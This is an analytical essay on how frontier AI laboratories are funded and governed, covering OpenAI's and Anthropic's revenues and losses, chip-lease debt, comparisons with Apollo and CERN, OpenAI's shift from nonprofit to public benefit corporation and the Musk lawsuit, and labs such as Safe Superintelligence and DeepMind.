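In 2025 OpenAI also spent $7.5 billion on providing its products and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. The total, $13.23 billion, was slightly more than customers paid. On these figures, revenue covered little beyond the cost of providing and selling the products, and investors paid for the research. The result for 2024 was almost the same, with $3.7 billion in revenue and $3.76 billion in these costs. The comparison is slightly unfair to selling products, because some of the marketing was an investment in later sales. But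 if OpenAI had sold nothing, it would have avoided these costs along with losing the revenue, and would have had about as much left for research.

Anthropic was in the same position until recently. In the first half of 2025, only 2% of its revenue remained after the costs of serving customers, marketing and fees to the firms that resell its models. A year later 66% remained, or about $10.8 billion, which was more than enough to cover the compute it used for research. Sales can evidently fund frontier research, but Anthropic was at or near the frontier before its sales could do so.

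OpenAI's revenue has also risen quickly, to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that its adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the loss was about $13.5 billion including the shares OpenAI gives employees as pay. The second figure is better for judging who pays, because employees who accept shares are also betting on future sales.

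OpenAI's forecasts show how uncertain such bets are. In early 2025, the company expected to spend about $8 billion more in 2026 than it took in. It raised that figure to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. By December it expected a shortfall of $45 billion. It expects revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion, but still expects to spend $40 billion more than it takes in.

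### How much customers have covered

Each developer's operating costs are its revenue plus its operating loss, and the share that customers covered is its revenue divided by those costs. The figures for Anthropic in 2025 and the two Chinese companies come from Epoch AI's breakdown of their spending.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $0.03 billion | $0.31 billion | 9% |
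| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $0.05 billion | $0.31 billion | 17% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $12.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $23.5 billion | 43% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion and costs of about $41 billion. Customers therefore covered roughly two-thirds of the costs, and investors hoping for future sales covered the rest. In 2025, the customers' share was closer to 40%.

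Investors funded most of the early work, so the claim that only sales can fund AGI is wrong as a description of the past. Expected sales mattered more than actual sales, and investors have even given billions to Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing to sell. Google and Meta, whose AI laboratories were among the five largest users of AI compute at the end of 2025, are also exceptions because they grew rich on advertising long before they sold access to a frontier model.

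A charity can sell products too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving customers, and a charity or public consortium with an equally good model could have put that surplus into research. It would have struggled earlier, when it had large bills and few customers and couldn't sell shares. In 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to raise billions of dollars.

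A rich government or a few very rich donors could have supplied the net $9.4 billion that Anthropic used up. But nobody knew in 2021 that Anthropic would succeed. A public funder might have needed to back several laboratories to find one like it, and most of the others might have failed. Private investors took that risk because a single success could repay them many times over, but voters would probably be less patient with the failures.

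### Borrowing against future rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Other companies buy the chips and build the data centres, often with borrowed money, and rent them to the laboratories. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to those plans.

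About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can sell the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders had little evidence of how a company as young as Anthropic would cope with a downturn, so the chipmaker Broadcom promised to absorb part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%.

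Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the protected lenders also get their money back first. Still, a difference of 2.75 percentage points on $24 billion comes to $660 million a year.

A government could use the same method. The lenders wanted someone who was certain to pay the rent, and a rich state is usually a safer bet than a chipmaker. A public laboratory with a state guarantee could probably borrow at least as cheaply as Anthropic did. But if the laboratory didn't sell its models, taxpayers would have to pay the rent every year for a result that nobody can promise. Committing to these payments for a decade is therefore a bigger obstacle to public AGI than raising the capital.

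### Against the great public projects

A non-commercial laboratory could leave out marketing and most of the cost of serving customers, but it would still need compute for research and training. Two rough calculations suggest that this compute now costs a leading company about $25 billion a year. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute spending for 2026 again goes to research and training, that share is $25 billion. If Anthropic still devotes two-thirds of its compute to research and its own use, as it did in the first half of the year, its third-quarter bill implies about $26 billion a year for that share.

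| Programme | Approximate cost in today's money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| First funding for the Genesis Mission | $0.3 billion | Announced December 2025 |
| CERN | Under $2 billion | One year |
| Research compute at one leading AI company | $25 billion | One year, at 2026 rates |
| Manhattan Project | $35 billion | 1942–1946 |
| Apollo programme | More than $300 billion | 1960–1973 |
| OpenAI's planned compute | $856 billion | To 2030 |
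| Anthropic's commitments | $895 billion | About ten years |

At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on compute, CERN's yearly budget would last less than three weeks. A CERN for AI at the frontier could therefore copy CERN's governance but would need a budget more than ten times larger. No existing charity could easily pay that much every year.

Apollo is the closer match. It cost an average of more than $20 billion a year in today's money, and the United States funded it for over a decade without expecting to earn anything back. A rich state that cared as much about AGI as America did about reaching the moon could afford the research compute of one leading laboratory. It would also have to pay research staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, including the shares they received, for the earlier models that Cottier and colleagues studied. A public laboratory couldn't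 offer shares, so it would have to attract them with higher salaries or a stronger sense of purpose.

No democratic government is currently spending on anything like this scale. The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, combines the computers and scientific data of the national laboratories into an AI platform for research. The Department of Energy's first announced investments came to a little over $320 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison understates the mission's resources, because the national laboratories already own powerful supercomputers. But the mission aims to speed up science and relies on AI companies as partners, so it is more a customer for frontier AI than a rival developer of it.

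Whether a government can afford a public project also depends on when it starts. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its compute estimate by more than 40% within five months. OpenAI's February forecast put the total at $665 billion through 2030, including nearly $440 billion for training. Spread over five years, the training portion is about $88 billion a year, several times Apollo's average. A government could match one company's research compute today, but by 2030 that might be politically impossible if the companies carry out their plans.

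Those plans may fall through, because they depend on investors who can change their minds. In December, OpenAI was still struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. If private funding runs out, a government might be able to buy idle data centres cheaply. Its spending would also look less small compared with that of companies that were cutting back.

### Would one project cost less?

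Supporters of a single public project reply that AGI would cost less than the companies' combined spending, since rivals pay several times for the same work. Their case is reasonable, because most research compute is used to find out what works and companies keep many of the answers secret. Several laboratories may therefore run the same failed experiment.

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough upper limit on the waste from duplicated research. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100 chips, of which OpenAI, the largest user, had about 1.7 million. If all five devoted half of their computing power to research, as OpenAI did, and the other four learned nothing OpenAI didn't already know, merging them would have saved about 2.2 million chips' worth of computing, or 36% of the total. The limit would be higher if the others devoted a larger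 share to research, as Anthropic has done.

The real saving would be lower, because rivals try different methods, and a single project that chose the wrong one would have no competing results to reveal the mistake. Inference offers no comparable saving, since users ask the same number of questions whether one laboratory answers them or five do. Competing developers also have more reason than a public monopoly would to cut prices and improve efficiency. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic, and Anthropic says that lower prices and greater efficiency make a task about 40% cheaper with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

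Duplicated work may also be worth paying for if it brings a result sooner, as the race to sequence the human genome probably did. In AI, private investors pay for most of the duplicated work, while taxpayers would pay for a single project's mistakes.

A non-commercial laboratory could spend far less if it followed the leading companies instead of trying to replace them. Once a company has shown that a method works, others can learn from its publications, study its model's behaviour or train on the model's answers. MiniMax spent only $141 million on research compute in a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Some of that saving came from a rival's work, as Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu caution that three companies are too few to show whether followers generally need fewer experiments. Even so, a public laboratory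 that followed the leaders might work on a budget that governments already consider normal. It would provide open access and independent research, but companies would still make the first AGI.

### Is slower spending a loss?

The argument from cost holds only if developers that raise less money do worse. People who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe might prefer a developer with less money. They can agree that sales and investors allow the fastest growth, and see that as a reason against commercial development.

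Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, or tenfold in around 17 months. Some of this growth comes from better chips, since the computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year. If developers held their training budgets constant, better chips alone would take almost six years to increase compute tenfold. Models would improve faster than that, because researchers would still find more efficient methods. But regulators and safety researchers would have years rather than months to study each new level of capability.

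The strength of this reply depends on whether the limit applies to all developers. If one country moved AGI development into a laboratory with a fixed budget while its rivals kept spending, it would mostly give up its place at the frontier. Less money could also make the laboratory more dangerous, because safety research needs staff and compute too, and managers in a hurry might cut it first. The reply supports a general limit on training, which could also bind companies, but it is a weak argument for changing the owner of a single laboratory.

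Company finances would make such a limit harder to accept, though not impossible. Anthropic owes most of its compute payments whether or not it trains new models. It could cover some of them by using research machines to serve customers, since demand for its products has exceeded its available compute. A pause in training might therefore raise its profits for a while. But it could later lose customers if a competitor that hadn't paused released a better model.

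Anews reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz finds the registration statement less bold. On his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but it will adopt the other measures for slowing frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

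## OpenAI's change from charity to company, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that began as a charity committed to open research and became a company that sells products. Its founders argued about the change by email, and many of those emails became public after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the others in 2024. OpenAI released a large part of them to defend itself, so the selection favours it. But the founders wrote the emails before they knew how things would turn out, so the emails are better evidence of motive than what either side has said since.

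### A charity that planned to publish

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If the project worked, its staff would earn what they might have made at a start-up. That pay plan conflicted with the nonprofit structure from the start, because a charity can't pay its surplus to owners.

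Altman's draft rules required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In a reply that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk said an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be a better legal structure. The founders went ahead with the nonprofit, and Musk and Altman became its co-chairs.

In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) said that a laboratory with no financial obligations could concentrate on benefiting humanity. It would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" over the next few years.

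The commitment to share had limits. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", which makes the original look less guarded than it was.

Three weeks after the announcement, the founders were already discussing when to stop publishing. Someone had sent Musk an essay on what might happen if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, agreed that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but it was "totally OK to not share the science".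 He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. When Musk later sued, OpenAI (2024) pointed out that he had replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

No investor had put in money yet, so the profit motive can't explain the plan to publish less. The public didn't know about the plan, though, and the laboratory's leaders expected to give up the openness that attracted some of its researchers.

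### How the founders came to need billions

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that top people produced the powerful ideas and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important. By June 2017, he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A big cluster had previously let a laboratory run many experiments side by side, which gave Google only a modest advantage over a university. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of chips and run a single experiment 100 times larger in about the same time.

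A month later he asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he believed OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

Donors could cover $18 million, but their donations fell far short of Sutskever's $10 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The total, about $135 million, was roughly a seventh of the billion it had announced and just over 1% of Sutskever's figure.

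By July 2017, Brockman was proposing that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year, in 2018 become a for-profit company making AI and hardware, and eventually turn into a government project. He put question marks in place of a date for the last stage. China was a reason for the change as well as money. Musk had just forwarded an article about the country's ambitions in AI and called it perhaps "another reason to change course".

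The talks failed over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the role of chief executive and initial control of the company, though he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that this structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI, even though OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and said they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

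That admission shows that expected wealth had affected the judgment of two founders who took the dangers of AGI seriously, even before the company existed or anyone had been paid in shares. They noticed this effect in time to refuse Musk's terms. Musk ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

In January 2018, Brockman still wanted OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because he considered its moral high ground its biggest tool. But he also reported that the wealthy people he had approached for funding had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI was also losing recruits, almost entirely over pay.

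Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and proposed merging it into Tesla. He resigned in February. In December, Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later, Musk replied that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." So when OpenAI gave up relying on donations, it was in danger of falling behind but not of closing.

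### A charter and a cap on profits

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This was its reason for keeping up with Google. Much of the later history depends on that premise, since a charity that rejected it could have studied safety for years on the donations OpenAI had.

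The charter also warned the public for the first time that safety and security concerns would probably lead OpenAI to publish less. The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that a promise to share plans openly disappeared from the mission statement the same year. In return, OpenAI made an unusual commitment to stop competing with and start helping any other careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

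In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal form balanced raising capital with serving the mission. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, set at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For example, if a first investor's $10 million returned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million.

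To protect the mission, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that put the charter ahead of their financial returns.

OpenAI did not yet intend to sell anything. It said it could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but this "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its technology through Microsoft, according to *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product*.

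### From papers to products

OpenAI had already begun to restrict what it released. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but published only a small version for fear that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November. By then, two recent graduates had recreated the software, according to Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020). OpenAI said that awareness of the risks had grown and that it hadn't seen evidence of misuse.

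The delay was temporary and nobody made money from it. With the next model, GPT-3, OpenAI published a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and in June it began selling access through a programming interface. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had said it would focus on technology and not on commercial products.

OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the model. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Few outsiders could afford to run such a large model anyway. And offering the model through an interface would let OpenAI cut off people who misused it. OpenAI also expected to learn from customers what goes wrong when people use AI, an early version of the argument for iterative deployment. Three months later, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. By then, tens of thousands of people had applied to use the interface.

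OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and presented it as a free research preview to gather feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. It had 100 million users within two months, and OpenAI began selling a paid version in February 2023. Helen Toner, one of the nonprofit's directors, later said the board learned of the launch from Twitter. If so, the board, which was legally responsible for the mission, had no say in the launch that did most to make OpenAI a consumer business.

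### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Its stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. Four of the six voted to remove him: Toner, Sutskever, the researcher Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the authority to remove Altman. But Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and had committed about $13 billion, offered him a job and promised to take any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who regretted his vote, also signed. Within five days Altman was back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board.

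The employees had a lot of money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if the company collapsed. They may have had other reasons to act, since many admired Altman and the board had explained very little. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position was defensible under the charter, but the directors couldn't act on it when the employees could take their knowledge to Microsoft in a weekend.

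A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, however, reported in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown in trust and was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The episode is stronger evidence about who held power than about what they wanted to use it for, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a simple contest between safety and profit.

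In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a nonprofit is trustworthy because the person in charge can't pocket the savings from cutting quality. OpenAI's directors met that condition, since most of those who dismissed Altman had no shares. But the charity had given its employees and investors a financial stake, and the six-person board needed their cooperation.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares and that it needed far more capital than it had expected. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 and could cut it to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

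The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have a legal duty to protect charitable assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on October 28, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
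|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first investors | No cap |
| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and a right to more if their price rises enough over 15 years |
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board | Foundation appoints and can remove the directors |
| When profit and mission conflict | Only directors without a stake vote | Directors balance both, but consider only the mission on safety and security |

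Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The nonprofit Foundation gave up a claim on future profits but kept the right to choose directors, although Fortune (2026) describes the change as the nonprofit ceding almost three-quarters of its control.

The value of that claim depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and staff a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually earned $1.2 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rules, but its 26% would bring it $312 billion. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, compared with $2.6 trillion from its 26%. The new terms are better for the nonprofit below about $1.35 trillion and worse above it. The $1 trillion is only an assumption, and the right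 to extra shares would narrow the gap. But in 2019, OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff, and by that forecast the nonprofit gave up most of what it stood to gain from AGI.

The attorneys general set conditions for not objecting. A safety and security committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to find at least one more director who was not on that board. The attorneys general also receive advance notice of major governance changes.

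At first, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's board must sometimes overrule the company, which is hard to do when nearly all its members also run the company. The power to halt a release is therefore the most valuable condition, if the committee is willing to use it.

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and OpenAI has described the Foundation as one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever. It promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI, without setting a deadline. By December 2025 it had awarded $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, which would be less than 1% of the value of its stake. Most of that stake is in shares,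 which the Foundation would have to sell before it could spend the money.

OpenAI also rewrote its stated aims. In its tax filing for 2024, it shortened its mission to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, dropping the word "safely". The change drew much criticism, but it is weak evidence of a new direction because OpenAI had used nearly the same wording in its charter and its 2019 announcement. The principles it issued in April 2026 depart more clearly from the charter. *Their principles* points out that they leave out the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it. According to Index.vn, they also tend to offer suggestions to the whole industry where the charter made commitments.

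### What the court decided

Musk's suit could have settled whether OpenAI was entitled to make these changes. He argued that his gifts, which various accounts put at $38 million to $45 million, had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by breaking it. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring and said it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In January 2026, she found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial. Musk said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

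The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk wanted OpenAI's nonprofit arm to be paid more than $100 billion and Altman and Brockman to be removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing to help his own AI company after failing to get control of OpenAI. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

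On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. The first question on the verdict form was about the deadline, and jurors had to skip the rest if he had missed it, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

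Musk promised to appeal. Because other parts of the case are still open, he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his promise to appeal. According to MLex (2026), the judge appointed a mediator in July for the remaining claims, which mostly concern competition, and for any others without a final judgment. A settlement could leave the issues about the mission permanently undecided. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, Ghosh, a law professor, said it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see" them resolved.

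### Did OpenAI have to change?

OpenAI's defenders say that a charity could never have reached the frontier, and the emails from 2017 and 2018 support them. When OpenAI still had no product to defend, Sutskever explained why compute had become decisive. Donations fell far short, and even Musk, who later sued over the change, agreed that OpenAI needed billions a year. They all underestimated the costs. Sutskever's estimate for building AGI was $10 billion in total, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

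The founders did not try very hard to raise money from sources other than investors. They considered and rejected a sale of digital tokens, and Brockman set no date for the government project. Their fundraising showed that rich people would rather invest than donate, as almost every charity finds, but it did not show how much a laboratory that refused investment could have raised, especially after GPT-3 had demonstrated what such funding could achieve.

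The opposing view, that the structure gave way once staff and investors had a fortune at stake, explains the later events better. OpenAI set its cap and voting rules in 2019, when it had about 100 employees and no product. In 2023, the staff and Microsoft forced the board to reverse its most important decision, and in 2025 the investors got the cap removed. The 2017 admission by Brockman and Sutskever makes this explanation more plausible because it shows that the same pressure affected people who were trying to resist it.

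Neither account explains OpenAI's loss of openness very well. In January 2016, long before OpenAI needed billions or had investors, Sutskever gave a safety reason for publishing less. By 2020 OpenAI was also giving a commercial reason, and listed it first. Both reasons support the same policy, so nobody can tell from OpenAI's behaviour how much each contributed.

Raising private money was therefore probably necessary, at least in 2019, for a laboratory determined to be at the front. Removing the cap is harder to excuse on those grounds. OpenAI did need huge sums by 2025, but partly because it had spent five years building a business that required them.

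### Would an open GPT-3 have mattered more?

Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, put less weight on the legal structure. They trace the main decisions behind today's AI systems and ask where different choices might have led. In OpenAI's case, they consider open research, which the company abandoned with GPT-3, "the most consequential pathway not taken". Selling access made the model an asset to protect rather than a result for others to build on. They argue that more people would have experimented with new methods if OpenAI had released the weights or formed a research consortium around them. Instead, a few laboratories now tune similar models to beat each other on the same tests.

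They also see the staged release of GPT-2 as the last chance to build a culture of releasing cautiously, watching what happens and consulting researchers. ChatGPT then tied OpenAI to a mass market, which brought legal risks and attention from regulators that a research laboratory doesn't face. They think this may have slowed progress towards AGI.

Their argument is persuasive about how the paid interface changed OpenAI, since a laboratory that depends on selling access has a permanent reason not to publish, but it is less persuasive about the rest of the field. Other groups soon released open models, including GPT-J from the volunteer collective EleutherAI and later Meta's Llama, and Fletcher and Vu Khan believe these probably sped up research overall. OpenAI's refusal may have delayed open research more than it prevented it.

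Releasing GPT-3 openly might not have ended OpenAI's business either. The model was so expensive to run that many customers would have paid someone to run it for them, as OpenAI pointed out. But Microsoft or Google could have offered the same service, probably more cheaply, and investors would have had less reason to fund the next model.

People who expect the danger to come from a few secretive companies would have welcomed faster and more varied experiments and will regret the choice made in 2020, but those who think AI is advancing too quickly may be glad of it and could cite Sutskever's 2016 email.

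### What one case can show

OpenAI is a single case with no comparison, so its history can't show how often non-commercial laboratories become companies, or what would have happened if this one had stayed a charity. Several of its circumstances were also unusual: it had a billionaire donor who wanted control, a single supplier of computers, and a product that grew faster than almost any before it.

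OpenAI is only one case, but it disproves the general claim that a nonprofit board with full legal authority is enough to keep a frontier laboratory to its mission. The board had that authority in November 2023 and still lost. A charity could still keep to its mission if its staff owned no shares and it had more than one source of computers, but nobody has tried that at the frontier.

OpenAI has abandoned or weakened several promises that it could drop without asking anyone, including its encouragement to publish, its plan to put off commercial products and its commitment to help a rival that got ahead. It also planned to end the nonprofit's control, until two attorneys general with legal power over charitable assets became involved.

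## Laboratories that sell nothing or give their models away

OpenAI is one of several laboratories whose founders wanted to keep AGI away from ordinary commercial pressure. Safe Superintelligence takes investors' money but sells nothing. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, relies on donors and two governments. The Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and the Swiss institutions behind the Apertus model publish almost everything they make. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, but it is a company, and a hedge fund funded it for years.

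| Developer | Aim | Main funding | Compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | About $8 billion from investors | Google's chips, with ten times more compute to come from Nvidia | Nothing public by mid-November 2026 |
| LawZero | Capable AI with no goals of its own | Donors, then up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | A dedicated site planned in Canada | Research papers |
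| Allen Institute for AI | Open AI research | Paul Allen's fortune, US science funding, Nvidia | About 1,000 chips for its 2025 model | OLMo models, with data and code |
| EleutherAI | Open research on how models work | Donations and grants | Mostly donated | Models, datasets and testing software |
| Apertus | A lawful, multilingual public model | Swiss public institutions | A national supercomputer | Two models, with data and code |
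| DeepSeek | AGI | A hedge fund, later also sales | About 2,000 chips for its V3 model | Open-weight models |

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind was set up in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had spent years after the sale asking for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They thought that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google turned them down, and DeepMind's managers told staff that spring that the talks were over.

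Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. DeepMind had no other source of money or computers on that scale, so it couldn't credibly threaten to leave. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its AI teams, and the combined laboratory now makes Gemini, which Google sells.

For most of a decade, DeepMind did well-funded research while selling almost nothing to the public. AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes from those years. DeepMind put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold. A rich company can evidently protect research from commercial pressure for a long time, but it can also stop doing so when a competitor threatens its main business.

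### Eight billion dollars and no product

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company sells no products, but it still says it will advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead.

Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, added $5 billion in July 2026. Some reports give a total of $7 billion, but these three rounds add up to $8 billion. The company has about 50 employees, so it has raised around $160 million per employee.

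That is still a modest sum at the frontier, where Anthropic would spend $8 billion on compute in about ten weeks at its third-quarter rate. Safe Superintelligence first used Google's chips, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), and Google's parent company is also an investor. The Nvidia deal should multiply Safe Superintelligence's compute by about ten. Even so, FutureSearch's central forecast for the company in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts, about 15% of what OpenAI already had in 2025.

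Outsiders know very little about Safe Superintelligence's research. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes job candidates leaving their phones in a signal-blocking cage before they enter the office. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells chips, invested after what it called rare access to the secret work. No independent safety scientist is known to have seen that work.

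In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), said that the company would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes. By November 14, SSI had still released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), which put the chance of any release before the end of the year at 5%.

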